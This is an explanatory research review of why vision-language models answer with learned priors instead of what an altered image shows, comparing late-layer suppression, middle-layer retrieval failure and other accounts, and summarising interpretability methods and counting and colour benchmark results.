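# Why vision-language models lose correct visual information: late-layer suppression and middle-layer retrieval failure

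## How a picture becomes an answer, and two explanations of where it gets lost

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes images as well as text. A user might give it a photograph and ask what colour the car is or how many chairs there are. The model's reply is sometimes wrong even when the picture is sharp and the question is easy. In some of these cases, the model's internal computation contains the right information, and researchers are trying to work out why that information doesn't reach the reply.

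A vision-language model shown a blue banana and asked its colour may answer "yellow". In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) ask whether such a model failed to register the blue or registered it and failed to act on it. Similarly, a model shown a dog with a fifth leg edited in may describe it as having four. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) runs this kind of test with a five-legged puma and the question "Is this an animal with 4 legs?"

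Both wrong answers would be right for an ordinary banana or dog. A model's prior is the answer that training makes likely before the picture contributes anything. This report calls a picture edited to contradict a prior an altered image, though most papers call it a counterfactual image. The wrong answer alone doesn't show what happened inside the model. A model would say "yellow" if it had no information about the banana's colour, or if it had the blue and lost it just before answering. The dog is even more ambiguous, because a model that overlooked one leg would count four, which is also the prior.

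### From pixels to a word

Most VLMs have three parts: an image encoder, an adapter and a language model (Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel, *What's in the Image?*, 2024). The encoder is a neural network that cuts the picture into small square patches and produces a vector, a list of numbers, for each patch. The adapter, also known as a projector or merger, is a much smaller network that converts these vectors into the format the language model uses for words. The converted vectors are called image tokens. In Qwen2.5-VL, an openly available model used in many of these experiments, these tokens enter the language model's input "like the embedding of any other token" (*A failure of Imagination*, 2026).

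The area each image token covers matters for counting. According to the technical report by Qwen (2025), the projector of the successor model Qwen3-VL merges each 2×2 block of encoder vectors into one image token. The encoder's patches are 16×16 pixels, so one image token covers 32×32 pixels, and a 512×512-pixel picture becomes 16 × 16 = 256 image tokens. A dog's leg in the middle distance might cover two or three of them.

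Not every model feeds in pictures this way. *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026) contrasts this design with one that inserts extra blocks between the language model's layers, where the text can draw on the picture. Qwen3-VL is a partial exception. It places image tokens in the input, but it also adds features from three depths of the encoder to the image tokens' vectors in the first three layers of the language model. Changing only the input image tokens therefore leaves some of the picture in place.

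The language model is a stack of layers. At every position in the input, whether it holds a piece of the picture or a piece of the question, the model keeps a running vector, and each layer adds to it. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues, in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, write the update as

$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + f_i^{\ell}$$

Here $h_i^{\ell}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a$ is the contribution of attention, and $f$ is the contribution of the feedforward block. Because each layer adds to this vector instead of replacing it, information that enters early can persist to the end, although later additions can outweigh or cancel it.

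Attention is the only operation that moves information between positions. Each position computes a weight for every position it may read from, then takes a weighted sum of vectors computed from those positions. A layer does this several times in parallel, in units called attention heads, each with its own weights. The feedforward block then transforms the vector at each position separately.

A mask restricts attention so that each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The picture usually comes before the question, so the image tokens can't attend to the question, and their vectors are the same whether the user asks about colour or legs. The model therefore has to select the visual information relevant to the question at later positions, which can attend to the image tokens.

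The last position of the prompt is the answer position, from which the model predicts the first word of its reply. After the final layer, an output layer compares the vector there with a stored vector for every word in the vocabulary and gives each word a score, or logit. (Strictly, the vocabulary consists of word pieces, but a colour or a single digit is often one piece.) A function called softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

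$$p(w) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

The denominator is the same for all words, so the difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If the logit for "yellow" is 2 higher than the logit for "blue", "yellow" is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable. Many experiments track this difference between the correct answer and the competing one.

Information seems to move from image tokens to later positions mostly in the middle layers, partly through the question's words. "Early", "middle" and "late" mean roughly the first, second and last third of the language model's layers. Layer 20 is therefore late in the 28-layer Qwen2-VL-7B, in the middle of the 32-layer LLaVA-1.5-7B, and early in the 80-layer Qwen2-VL-72B. These thirds are only a guide. *ReLoop-UME* (2026), which works with three small Qwen models, warns against assuming that a fixed fraction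 of depth serves the same function in each. In one of them, Qwen3.5-2B, only six of the 24 layers use full attention.

### Four places to lose the answer

In late-layer suppression, the correct answer leads at the answer position in earlier layers, and another answer overtakes it in the last ones. For the banana, the running vector would favour "blue" somewhere in the middle of the model, and the late layers would then add enough in favour of "yellow" to reverse the order, even if nothing erased the blue. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026) call the version they study in *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong* "late-layer textual override". The "arbitration failure" of Nooralahzadeh and colleagues is broader and covers any case in which the model encodes the visual information but the prior still determines the answer, whether or not "blue" was ever ahead.

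In middle-layer retrieval failure, the loss happens earlier. The image tokens contain the detail, but the layers that normally carry such details to the answer position don't carry this one. In the dog example, the image tokens would encode all five legs, but little more than "dog" and "legs" would reach the answer position. The late layers would then have no correct answer to suppress, and they would supply "four" because nothing at the answer position indicated a different number.

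One proposal is that the two explanations apply to different kinds of information. Suppression would affect salient features, which are visible across much of an object or picture, such as an object's colour or the presence of a large object. Retrieval failure would affect localised details, which sit in small or separate parts of the picture, especially the number of objects.

A simpler explanation than either is that the encoder lost the information. If two thin legs fall within the same patch, or training did not reward the encoder for distinguishing them, the language model never receives information about the fifth leg. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tentatively explains a model's error about fingers this way, because internal features that respond to groups of three objects in other pictures were absent for that one.

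The remaining explanation is readout failure, in which the count reaches the answer position but in a form that the output layer turns into the wrong word. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues, 2026) considers both this possibility and the simpler one that the count is absent. Readout failure is possible because the output layer scores each word by how far the running vector points in that word's direction. The vector can differ between five things and four along another direction that barely affects the scores of "five" and "four".

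*Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (Pang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) divides counting into telling objects apart, sensing how many there are, and putting a number word to that quantity. A failure in the first step corresponds to loss in the encoder, and a failure in the last corresponds to readout failure. The paper's middle hypothesis, that the quantity signal fades on its way through the language model, partly overlaps with retrieval failure, since the signal could fade at the image tokens before the model tries to retrieve it.

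Both explanations can apply to the same error. A model might transfer only weak information about the fifth leg to the answer position, enough to put "five" slightly ahead for a few layers before a strong prior overtakes it. This meets the definition of late-layer suppression, but better transfer in the middle layers might have prevented it.

### Why a count might be easier to lose than a colour

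A plausible hypothesis is that counts suffer more from retrieval failure than colours do because colour is stored redundantly. Suppose the banana covers 60 of the 256 image tokens. Each of those 60 vectors can carry "blue" by itself, so an attention head that reads any handful of them picks up the colour, and missing half of them makes no difference.

The number in "five legs" may not be stored in any one group of image tokens, since one group shows a front leg and another a hind leg. To get the number, the model has to find every leg, leave out the tail, count each leg only once even if it spans two patches, and combine the results. El-Shangiti and colleagues list similar requirements for counting in general, ending with the step from visual evidence to an exact number. An error at any step changes the answer, whereas the model can still get a colour right from only some of the relevant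 tokens.

The mask also prevents image tokens from attending to the question. Either those tokens must encode the number of legs in advance, along with everything else a user might ask about, or later positions must gather information about the legs after the word "legs" has appeared. Gathering it takes layers, and a model has a fixed number of them. *Getting to the Point* (2026) suggests that larger counts may need more layers, until the model runs out.

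However, the encoder has its own attention and processes the whole picture at once, so it could form a count and write it into many image tokens. The number would then be as redundant as a colour. How widely the information is spread also matters more than whether it is a colour or a number. Whether a field holds one cow or a whole herd is visible at a glance, while the colour of one shirt button is a localised detail that should also be easily lost if the hypothesis is right.

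### How researchers look inside

The logit lens applies the model's output layer to the running vector at an intermediate layer, to see which word would be most probable if the model stopped there. Li and colleagues use it to compute, at each layer, the logarithm of the ratio of the picture answer's probability to the rival answer's, which is positive when the picture's answer is more probable. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues compare logits directly and take the highest score among six written forms of each answer, so that a preference for "Blue" over "blue" isn't mistaken for a loss of the colour. The lens can mislead because the output layer matches the format of the final layer, and earlier layers may represent the same content differently. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) calls this problem representational drift and describes the plain logit lens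 as unreliable for some models.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property, such as the true count, from a model's internal vectors. It doesn't depend on the output layer, so it can find information that the logit lens misses. El-Shangiti and colleagues train separate probes for the true count, the model's own answer and whether that answer is wrong. They compare the directions used by the true-count and own-answer probes with a score that is near 1 when the directions coincide and near 0 when they have little in common.

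What a probe on image tokens finds depends on how much of the work it does itself. Pang and colleagues train theirs to decide, for each image token, whether it shows a black stone on a Go board, and then add up the decisions:

$$N_H = \sum_{i=1}^{L} f(z_i)$$

Here $z_i$ is the vector of image token $i$, and $f$ returns 1 for a stone and 0 otherwise. If the sum is right, the image tokens contain all the information needed for the count. This doesn't show that they contain the count itself, because the researcher did the adding. The model could still fail to retrieve the information it needs. A probe can also succeed on information that the model never uses, so Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, treat whether information is available and whether it influences the answer as separate questions.

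Some experiments use attention weights to measure how strongly the answer position draws on the relevant part of the picture. The weights show where the information comes from, but not how it affects the answer. Researchers have to intervene in the computation to learn that.

Attention knockout prevents certain positions from attending to certain others in chosen layers. The experimenter sets the relevant entries of the attention mask to minus infinity, which makes those attention weights zero, and measures how far the probability of the original answer falls. A large fall means that the blocked route mattered. A small fall is harder to interpret. *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) points out that blocking the image in late layers may have little effect because the visual information has already moved into the question's positions.

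Activation patching copies an internal vector from one run of the model into another to see whether the answer changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish two directions. Copying a vector from a run that gives the right answer into one that doesn't tests whether that vector is sufficient to restore the answer. Copying the other way tests whether the vector being replaced was necessary. A vector can pass one test and fail the other. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) adds that a successful restoration doesn't show that the patched part is the only mechanism, since patching other parts might also have restored the answer.

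Patching reveals only what differs between the two runs, so what it can find depends on the pair chosen. Zhou and colleagues keep the question fixed and change the picture, for instance from a two-legged to a three-legged ostrich, to trace the effect of the visual edit. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues, 2026) keeps the picture fixed and changes the question, from the colour of the strawberry "here" to the colour a strawberry "usually" has, to trace how the model chooses between the picture and its prior knowledge. The result also depends on whether the experimenter copies the vector at the answer position alone or the vectors at all positions, because a picture's information starts out spread over many image tokens.

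Two related interventions, ablation and steering, need no second run. Ablation replaces the output of a component, such as one attention head, with zeros. Steering adds a vector to the running vector, and the added vector points in a direction the researcher associates with some answer. A researcher can also strengthen attention to part of the picture. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) adds $\log \alpha$ to the attention scores of chosen image tokens, which multiplies their weights by $\alpha$ before they are rescaled to sum to one with the other weights.

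### What each account predicts

The four accounts lead to different expectations when a wrong answer matches the prior. The middle-layer intervention makes later positions read more strongly from the relevant image tokens, and the late-layer intervention switches off components that raise the score of the answer favored by the prior.

| Account | Logit lens at the answer position | Probe on image tokens | Probe at the answer position | Stronger reading from the image in middle layers | Prior-favouring components off in last layers |
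|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late-layer suppression | Correct answer leads, then falls behind | Finds the detail | Finds the detail from the middle layers on | Little change, as the detail has already arrived | Correct answer returns |
| Middle-layer retrieval failure | Correct answer never leads | Finds the detail | Doesn't find it | Correct answer appears | Prior weakens, but the correct answer doesn't replace it |
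| Loss in the encoder | Correct answer never leads | Doesn't find it | Doesn't find it | No improvement, as there is nothing to read | Prior weakens, but the correct answer doesn't replace it |
| Readout failure | Correct answer never leads | Finds the detail | Finds it, even in the last layers | Little change | Little change, though steering towards the correct word helps |

The logit lens can identify late-layer suppression, but it gives the same result for the other three accounts. It can't detect readout failure because it uses the same output layer that is at fault. Telling these three accounts apart requires probes in two places, and the probe at the answer position matters most for distinguishing retrieval failure from readout failure. A probe that finds nothing is weaker evidence than one that succeeds, because a better probe might have found the detail.

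The interventions don't separate the two explanations as cleanly as they appear to in the table. Reading the image more strongly could also help under late-layer suppression, if the extra signal for "blue" is large enough to outweigh the late boost to "yellow". One popular experiment hardly separates the explanations at all. If a researcher copies the answer position's vector from a correct run into an incorrect run at one of the last layers, the answer should change whichever explanation is right, because by then the vector contains the result of all the earlier layers. Heimersheim and Nanda make this point about late patches in general.

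### Two conflicts that papers often merge

The picture of a blue banana conflicts with a prior the model learned in training. The prompt doesn't mention yellow, so an answer of "yellow" can only come from that prior. The five-legged dog creates the same kind of conflict, as do the pictures of Alzahrani and colleagues, who change the number of ears, wheels or legs in a small region and leave the rest unchanged.

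Li and colleagues instead study what happens when a picture conflicts with a false sentence in the prompt. They show a model a red car with a text stating that the car is blue. The model can get this wrong without any expectation about the colour of cars, because the word "blue" is in its input and attention can copy it to the answer position. A model trained to follow its user may also give weight to what the user has written, a problem that doesn't arise with a blue banana.

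In both conflicts, the picture's answer can lose to a rival answer in the late layers, but the rival arrives by a different route in each. It comes from the model's weights in the banana case and from other positions when the prompt contains a false sentence. An intervention that blocks one route may leave the other open, so evidence of late-layer suppression under a false sentence is at most suggestive about the banana case.

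Whether the prior is the correct answer depends on the wording of the question. Lietzow and colleagues compare the conflict between picture and prior to a familiar one in text-only models, where a passage in the prompt contradicts what the model learned. But in the condition they concentrate on, the model is asked what colour a strawberry usually is, so "red" is correct and reporting the blue in the picture is a mistake. The parts of a model that favour the prior therefore help it answer correctly here, although they cause the error in the banana example.

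Much of the work on counting involves neither conflict. Pang and colleagues use stones on Go boards, and El-Shangiti and colleagues use up to nine objects on a white background. No one has a firm expectation about how many stones a board should hold, so a wrong count is poor evidence that a prior suppressed the correct one. It can still show whether the error arose in the encoder, the transfer or the readout.

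## What models answer when a picture breaks expectations

The simplest way to study these errors is to edit a picture, ask about the edited part and record the answer. Such tests need no access to a model's internal vectors, so they also work on closed commercial models. Researchers compare the model's accuracy on edited and ordinary images and check which wrong answer it gives.

### Small counts with a strong prior

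Alzahrani and colleagues built their test set, CounterCount, from 554 pairs of images. A pair might show a car with four wheels and the same car with six. An image generator produced the pictures, and people checked every pair. The 379 subjects include animals, flags, logos, food and buildings. Most counts are small because models count small numbers best, which makes an error less likely to come from poor counting.

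Sixteen models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, answered questions such as "How many wheels does this car have?" with step-by-step reasoning switched off. They chose from four options, which always included the number in the altered image and the usual number. For comparison, 25 people who had passed a short qualifying test answered each question within 25 seconds, and the majority answer counted.

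People scored 98.9% on ordinary images and 97.5% on altered ones, so the edits were clear enough to count. The models averaged 91.6% on ordinary images and 49.5% on altered ones. On the altered images, they gave the usual count 39.1% of the time and another wrong number 11.4% of the time, so 77% of their wrong answers were the usual count. If they had picked randomly among the three wrong options, that share would be about 33%. The options don't seem to cause the problem, since accuracy on altered images was similar (46.8%) when the models completed a sentence instead.

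Accuracy on ordinary images poorly predicts accuracy on altered ones, because a model can answer questions about ordinary images from its prior alone. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score on ordinary images, 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on altered ones. Gemma-4-31B, an openly available model, scored 64.6% on the altered images.

When a part has been added, as with the five-legged dog, a model can also arrive at the usual count by missing one part. The images with parts removed are more informative because a model that misses a leg on a three-legged dog should answer "two", which is further from the usual count. Yet the models returned the usual count for 64–67% of the images with parts removed, compared with 22–36% of those with parts added. A prior favoring the usual count can explain this result, but missed parts can't.

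Alzahrani and colleagues suggest that a missing part is easier to overlook than an extra one. The wording of the questions may also contribute, because "How many tails does this cat have?" implies at least one, and some CounterCount edits reduce the count to zero.

*Vision Language Models are Biased* reported an even larger failure in an earlier test. Its VLMBias set includes 91 animals with one added leg (23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals). Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, averaged 2.12% accuracy on these animals, though all five had scored 100% on a sample of unmodified pictures. Over the whole set, which also covers logos, flags, board games and optical illusions, accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.7% of all answers were the expected wrong one.

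The 2% and 49.5% figures come from different edits as well as different models, so the difference between them doesn't measure progress between 2025 and 2026. CounterCount includes large changes, such as a giraffe with five heads. Every animal in VLMBias has exactly one extra leg, so a model that misses one leg gives the same answer as a model that follows its prior.

VLMBias also tests models on pictures for which they learned no usual answer in training. These pictures show grids of dice or tally marks in which the number of marks follows a regular pattern except in one cell. The models counted the marks in that cell correctly 22.4% of the time, and 56% of their wrong answers continued the pattern of the surrounding cells. A model's expectation can therefore come from the rest of the picture, so an answer that matches the expectation isn't always evidence of a prior from training.

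### What weakens the pull of the usual count

If models give the usual count because they recognise the subject, making the subject harder to recognise should improve their accuracy. Alzahrani and colleagues kept the counted parts sharp and blurred everything else. Accuracy on altered images rose by 4.3 points, and the share of answers giving the usual count fell by 4.8 points. The models could probably still recognise the subject in many cases, since a sharp leg or feather can be enough to identify a bird.

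The models did about as badly when the question said "this animal" as when it said "this parrot", so the picture alone is enough to trigger the prior. But text can strengthen it. In VLMBias, writing a name such as "Adidas" on the altered picture lowered accuracy by another two to six points.

A warning that some images were altered, with the instruction "Count only what you actually see", raised accuracy in CounterCount to 53.8%. People's accuracy barely changed because they were already counting from the picture. Alzahrani and colleagues also let four of the models reason before answering, which raised accuracy by 3.8 points with answer options and 4.6 with sentence completion. Blurring, warning and reasoning each closed only about a tenth of the gap between models and people.

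Removing the background helped much more in VLMBias. Accuracy rose from 17.05% to 38.14%, while the share of answers that wrongly gave the usual value fell from 75.7% to 35.1%. That fall was almost twice the gain in accuracy, so many of the answers that no longer gave the usual value were still wrong.

Longer reasoning had a similar effect in models without image tools. Their accuracy on VLMBias rose with reasoning length to a peak of about 40%, then declined, even though they gave the usual value less and less often. Harder questions may have prompted longer reasoning, so the decline doesn't prove that the extra length did harm. Still, relying less on the prior wasn't enough to produce the right count.

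Worked examples provide a stronger test of whether a model can count the parts. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) placed up to 32 pictures with questions and correct answers in the prompt before asking about a new picture. They balanced the answers in these examples and, where possible, the number of ordinary and altered images.

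With 16 examples, Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy at counting legs rose by 32.6 percentage points on altered images and fell by 7.0 on ordinary ones. For animal colours, it rose by 15.3 points on altered images and fell by 3.8 on ordinary ones. Wang and colleagues argue that the model could already count the legs and that the examples made it rely less on the prior. This is plausible because the examples contain no information about the new picture.

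The examples also show that unusual counts are common in the test, which makes an unusual answer a better guess. The loss on ordinary images suggests that this sometimes led the model to replace a correct usual answer with an unusual one. The benefit depends on the model as well as the prompt. Smaller versions of the model gained much less, 8.6 points at 8B and 11 at 4B. *Vision Language Models are Biased* had earlier reported that examples of altered animals didn't help the models it tested, and that some reasoning models' responses expressed doubt about whether the examples were valid.

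### Counts beside colours and relations

*CDH-Bench* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares 100 pairs of images for each of three kinds of anomaly, so it can show whether models fail differently on counts than on other properties. Counting anomalies include a hand with six fingers, attribute anomalies include a blue banana or transparent wood, and relational anomalies include a mouse hunting a cat.

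Eight models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, answered each question in two formats. The yes/no question names both possibilities, as in "Does the chicken have 2 wings and not 6 wings?" The multiple-choice question has four options, including the usual answer. These are the averages over the eight models:

| Anomaly | Altered images, yes/no | Altered images, multiple choice | Ordinary images, multiple choice | Multiple-choice errors at the usual answer |
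|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 79% | 62% | 88% | 63% |
| Attribute | 72% | 65% | 94% | 88% |
| Relational | 75% | 74% | 95% | 76% |

Counting is the easiest category in the yes/no format and the hardest in multiple choice. The figures don't fully support the paper's claim that counting is the most persistent source of degradation. In multiple choice, accuracy falls by 26 points for counting and 29 for attributes from ordinary to altered images. Counting scores are lower partly because the models also make more counting mistakes on ordinary images.

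The last column is more relevant to the proposed division between salient features and localised details. In all eight models, counting errors matched the usual answer less often than attribute errors did. This suggests that attribute errors come mostly from the prior, while counting errors come from both the prior and ordinary miscounting. GPT-5.4 gave the usual answer in 88% of its attribute errors but only 54% of its counting errors. For Gemini 3.1 Pro the figures were 81% and 43%, and its counting accuracy was almost the same on altered images (79%) as on ordinary ones (80%).

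Part of this difference may come from the answer options. A miscount could plausibly give either three or four fingers, whereas a model is unlikely to choose a random colour for a banana. The attribute category also includes temperature and physical state, so it is broader than the salient features in the proposed division. The comparison gives that division some support, but it doesn't isolate colour.

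The analysis so far assumes that the usual answer is the one the prior favours. Chen, Hu and Luo (2026), in *When Model Priors Conflict with Visual Evidence*, checked this by scoring the answer options with and without the picture. They tested Qwen3-VL-32B and LLaVA-1.6-34B on images from CDH-Bench. In most categories, wrong answers about altered images tended to match the option the model scored highest without the picture, especially for counts and relations. That option was usually the correct answer for the ordinary image in the pair. The prior therefore explains these errors better than a general tendency to pick, say, the smallest number.

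Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, found that models relied more on prior knowledge when counting. Eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, followed the prior in 77.9% of their answers to counting questions about altered images. This was the highest rate among five subjects, ahead of fashion items at 68.4%. However, the prompts drew attention to the usual fact before the question, so these rates are probably higher than they would be with neutral wording.

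The same test included crops and enlarged views of the relevant region. Even the best of these views lowered counting accuracy by an average of 3.1 points. Enlarging the parts should have helped if models miscounted only because the parts were too small for the encoder. The result is therefore mild evidence against low resolution as the only cause, though a model may still have to separate the parts and add them up in an enlarged picture.

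### Many objects and no usual answer

When a model miscounts objects that have no usual number, such as 18 cranes in a photograph, the error suggests a limit on counting more than a prior. The clearest sign of such a limit is an error rate that rises with the number of objects.

*Give the Model a Finger* (Jia, Geng and colleagues, 2026) measured this limit in nine models with black dots on a white background. A model's limit is the largest number of dots up to which its smoothed accuracy stays at 80% or above. It was 3 for Grok 4.20, between 6 and 7 for Grok 4.5 and two Qwen3-VL models, 20 for Claude Sonnet 5, and 150 for both Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some estimates are uncertain, with an interval of 6 to 50 for Sonnet 5, but the models still differ widely. Beyond their limits, the two Gemini models usually undercounted.

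The models counted objects in photographs less accurately than they counted dots. With 8 to 80 objects in a picture, Gemini 3.7 Flash gave the exact number 52% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 24% of the time. A counting limit measured on dots therefore doesn't carry over directly to real objects, which vary in shape and overlap.

In CounterCount, Sonnet 5 answered correctly on fewer than half of the altered images, even though most of the counts were small. It can count 20 dots, so it can presumably count to five or six, and the size of the numbers alone is unlikely to explain its errors. Legs are harder to tell apart than dots, which may contribute. The model's 96.9% accuracy on ordinary images doesn't rule this out, because prior knowledge gives the right answer there without counting.

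Counting limits also affect CounterCount. Accuracy on altered images fell from 69% when the picture showed two parts to 20% when it showed seven or more. Accuracy on ordinary images did not decline in this way, because the usual count was correct however large it was. Models did worst on altered images of insects and other crawling creatures, which typically have six or more legs. They answered 20% of these correctly and gave the usual count for 73%. A prior and a limit on counting can thus contribute to the same error, because a prior more easily overrides an unreliable count from the picture.

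In *ReactBench*, Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested altered attributes and dense counting on the same models. To alter attributes, they edited real photographs, such as by giving a squirrel quills instead of fur. For dense counting, they used unedited photographs of many objects of one kind. Eleven models answered both directly and with step-by-step reasoning.

Reasoning improved accuracy on altered attributes for nine of the eleven models and raised the average across all eleven by about 4 points. It lowered accuracy on dense counting for every model, by about 7 points on average. Qwen3-VL-4B, for example, gained 7.1 points on attributes and lost 20.1 on counting. These opposite effects suggest that the two kinds of error have different causes. Reasoning may let a model revise the usual answer, while listing many objects in text may make it more likely to skip one or count it twice.

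Whether reasoning helps seems to depend on whether the main obstacle is a prior or a large number of objects, not simply on whether the question is about an attribute or a count. Reasoning also helped with the altered counts in CounterCount, where the numbers were mostly small and the prior was strong.

Step-by-step reasoning may also harm dense counting only in certain models. Jia and colleagues used photographs from the same source, the FSC-147 collection, and found no clear loss from step-by-step reasoning in any of their nine models. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite improved from 23% to 41%. Some of these models perform hidden reasoning even when asked for a direct answer, which would make the two conditions more alike. When counting dots, however, the two Qwen3-VL models lost 20 and 30 points of accuracy. The *ReactBench* result is therefore good evidence of different faults in the older and smaller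 open models it tested, but not of a general rule about reasoning and counting.

Models can often give an approximate count even when they can't give the exact one. In *ReactBench*, they gave the exact count 23.8% of the time and chose the right range 50.9% of the time. Random guessing among the four ranges would be right 25% of the time, so the models are worse at estimating than 50.9% suggests.

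### Why the answer doesn't locate the fault

An answer at the usual count shows that the prior outweighed whatever information about the picture was available when the answer formed. It doesn't show how much information that was. A simple model of the five-legged dog makes the ambiguity clear:

$$\frac{p(4 \mid \text{picture})}{p(5 \mid \text{picture})} = \frac{p(4)}{p(5)} \times \frac{p(\text{picture} \mid 4)}{p(\text{picture} \mid 5)}$$

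The first ratio on the right is the strength of the prior, and the second is the evidence from the picture. Suppose the prior favours "four" by 100 to 1. If strong evidence for five legs reaches the answer position and favours "five" by 20 to 1, the combined odds still favour "four" by 5 to 1. If no evidence arrives, the odds stay at 100 to 1. The model answers "four" in both cases.

The problem can arise even if a vision-language model doesn't carry out this calculation. Late-layer suppression would fit a case where the prior outweighs strong visual evidence, and middle-layer retrieval failure would fit one where the evidence is missing. Even the final probabilities wouldn't distinguish the two, because a prior of 5 to 1 with no evidence gives the same result as a prior of 100 to 1 with strong evidence of 20 to 1 against it.

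Errors that grow with the number of objects are just as ambiguous, because any of three faults would produce them. With more objects, the encoder has more chances to merge neighbouring ones, and the language model has more information to collect from the image tokens. Readout failure could also become more likely, if the internal vectors for 17 and 18 are more alike than those for 2 and 3.

Changing the prompt helps a little in locating the failure. In the usual design, the encoder processes the picture separately from the text, so its output is the same with or without a warning or worked examples. If a new prompt produces a correct answer that isn't a lucky guess, the encoder must have preserved enough information to give it. But the prompt can affect every layer of the language model, so it might improve the transfer of the count in the middle layers or reduce the late boost to the usual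 answer. Blurring the picture is even less informative, because it changes the encoder's input.

Alzahrani and colleagues conclude, partly from attention measurements, that models have the visual evidence but underuse it. This fits either account, since a model would underuse a correct count if it failed to retrieve it from the image tokens or if its last layers favored a different answer.

When models reason in writing, they sometimes appear to find the correct information and then override it with the prior. Zhou and colleagues used a language model to sort the errors that the tested models made about altered attributes after step-by-step reasoning. In 13.2% of these errors, the tested model mentioned the altered attribute and then returned to the usual one. In another 49.8%, it stated the usual attribute without examining the picture closely. In the first group, retrieval had succeeded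 at least once, because the altered attribute appeared in the model's text. But the reversal took place over many generated words, whereas late-layer suppression happens between layers while the model computes a single word. The second group is harder to interpret, because we can't tell from text that never mentions the altered attribute whether the model's internal vectors contained it.

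## Reading the model's preferred answer at each layer

The logit lens can provide evidence that a model's written reasoning can't, because it shows how the scores of the correct answer and its rival change from layer to layer at the answer position. Several studies find that the correct answer leads in earlier layers and then loses to its rival in late ones, as expected from late-layer suppression. In some of these studies, though, the early lead may depend little on the image.

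### True words that fade in captions

The claim comes from Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), who studied why models describe objects that aren't in the picture in *MLLM Can See?*. They showed 500 photographs to LLaVA-1.5-7B and collected the nonexistent objects it mentioned. Then they gave the model its own text up to each mistake and used the logit lens to see which words were candidates to come next.

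In the example traces, true words such as "umbrella" and "blue" had high probabilities from layer 18 of 32. The false words "bird" and "green" became probable only around layer 30, when the probabilities of the true words fell sharply, and were more probable than the true words by the final layer. Across the whole sample, a true word was more probable than the false one by a set margin mainly between layers 20 and 28.

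Wang, Chen and colleagues then ran the model without the picture to find out where the false words came from. In 91.05% of cases the false word was still among the likely candidates, and they concluded that the language model's prior knowledge had suppressed what the model had recognised. But their candidate list covers 90% of the probability, so it may include many ordinary continuations, both true and false. The 91% figure would mean more if we could compare it with the rate for true words.

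The traces also don't show how often fading causes a false object. The analysis kept only cases in which a true word was still among the model's final candidates, so it excludes cases where the true word had dropped out or never appeared. A caption also has no single correct next word, since "umbrella" and "bird" can both follow "a", whereas "blue" and "yellow" are rival answers to one question. Even in layers 20–28, the candidate that reached the highest probability was a true word only 62% of the time.

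### A picture against a false description

Li and colleagues tested a cleaner conflict, in which the picture supports one answer to each question and a text supports another. Their dataset, Conflict-VQA, contains 5,969 questions about photographs. For each scene, GPT-4o wrote two descriptions of three to five sentences, nearly identical except for one statement. In a kitchen scene, for example, the true description says that a man's hair is gray, and the false one says that it is blonde. Two researchers checked every item. With the false description, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy fell from 91.3% to 75.6%, and the other four models also lost accuracy.

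Li and colleagues traced each model's errors only on questions that it had answered correctly in all five trials with the true description. This left 1,212 questions for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 5,252 for Qwen3-VL-8B. They intended the filter to exclude perception errors, so that the remaining failures would show how the model handles conflict.

The true description contains the answer, so a model could pass the filter by copying "gray" from the text without using the picture. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered only 38.7% of all the questions correctly with the true description, so models don't always copy. Still, asking the questions with no description would have better tested what each model could get from the picture.

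The main measure is the Modal Dominance Ratio (MDR), which compares the probabilities of the two answers at layer $\ell$:

$$\text{MDR}^{(\ell)} = \log \frac{P^{(\ell)}(\text{visual answer})}{P^{(\ell)}(\text{text answer})}$$

Suppose that in a middle layer "gray" has a probability of 0.30 and "blonde" has 0.10. The MDR is log 3, or +1.10. If the final probabilities are 0.05 and 0.60, the MDR is log(1/12), or −2.48. The sign changes where the text's answer becomes more probable than the picture's. The ratio doesn't depend on how probable the two answers are overall, so probabilities of 0.0003 and 0.0001 would also give +1.10, even though the model would be far from giving either answer.

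In LLaVA-1.6-7B, the average MDR stayed positive through all 32 layers when the model answered correctly, whether the description was true or false. When the model followed a false description, the average was positive in the early and middle layers but negative in the late ones. This reversal is the clearest published support for late-layer suppression, at least for conflicts between image and text.

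Li and colleagues also measured the direction of the change in each case. They found the layer where the probabilities concentrated most sharply on a few words, at 25–40% of the model's depth. From that layer onward, they located the largest change in the probabilities between neighbouring layers and compared the average MDR before and after it. The MDR fell in 85% of failures. It rose in 89% of cases where the model resisted a false description and in 91% of correct answers given with a true description. The abrupt changes came at similar depths in failures and in correct answers with a true description, so late layers can strengthen the visual answer as well as weaken it.

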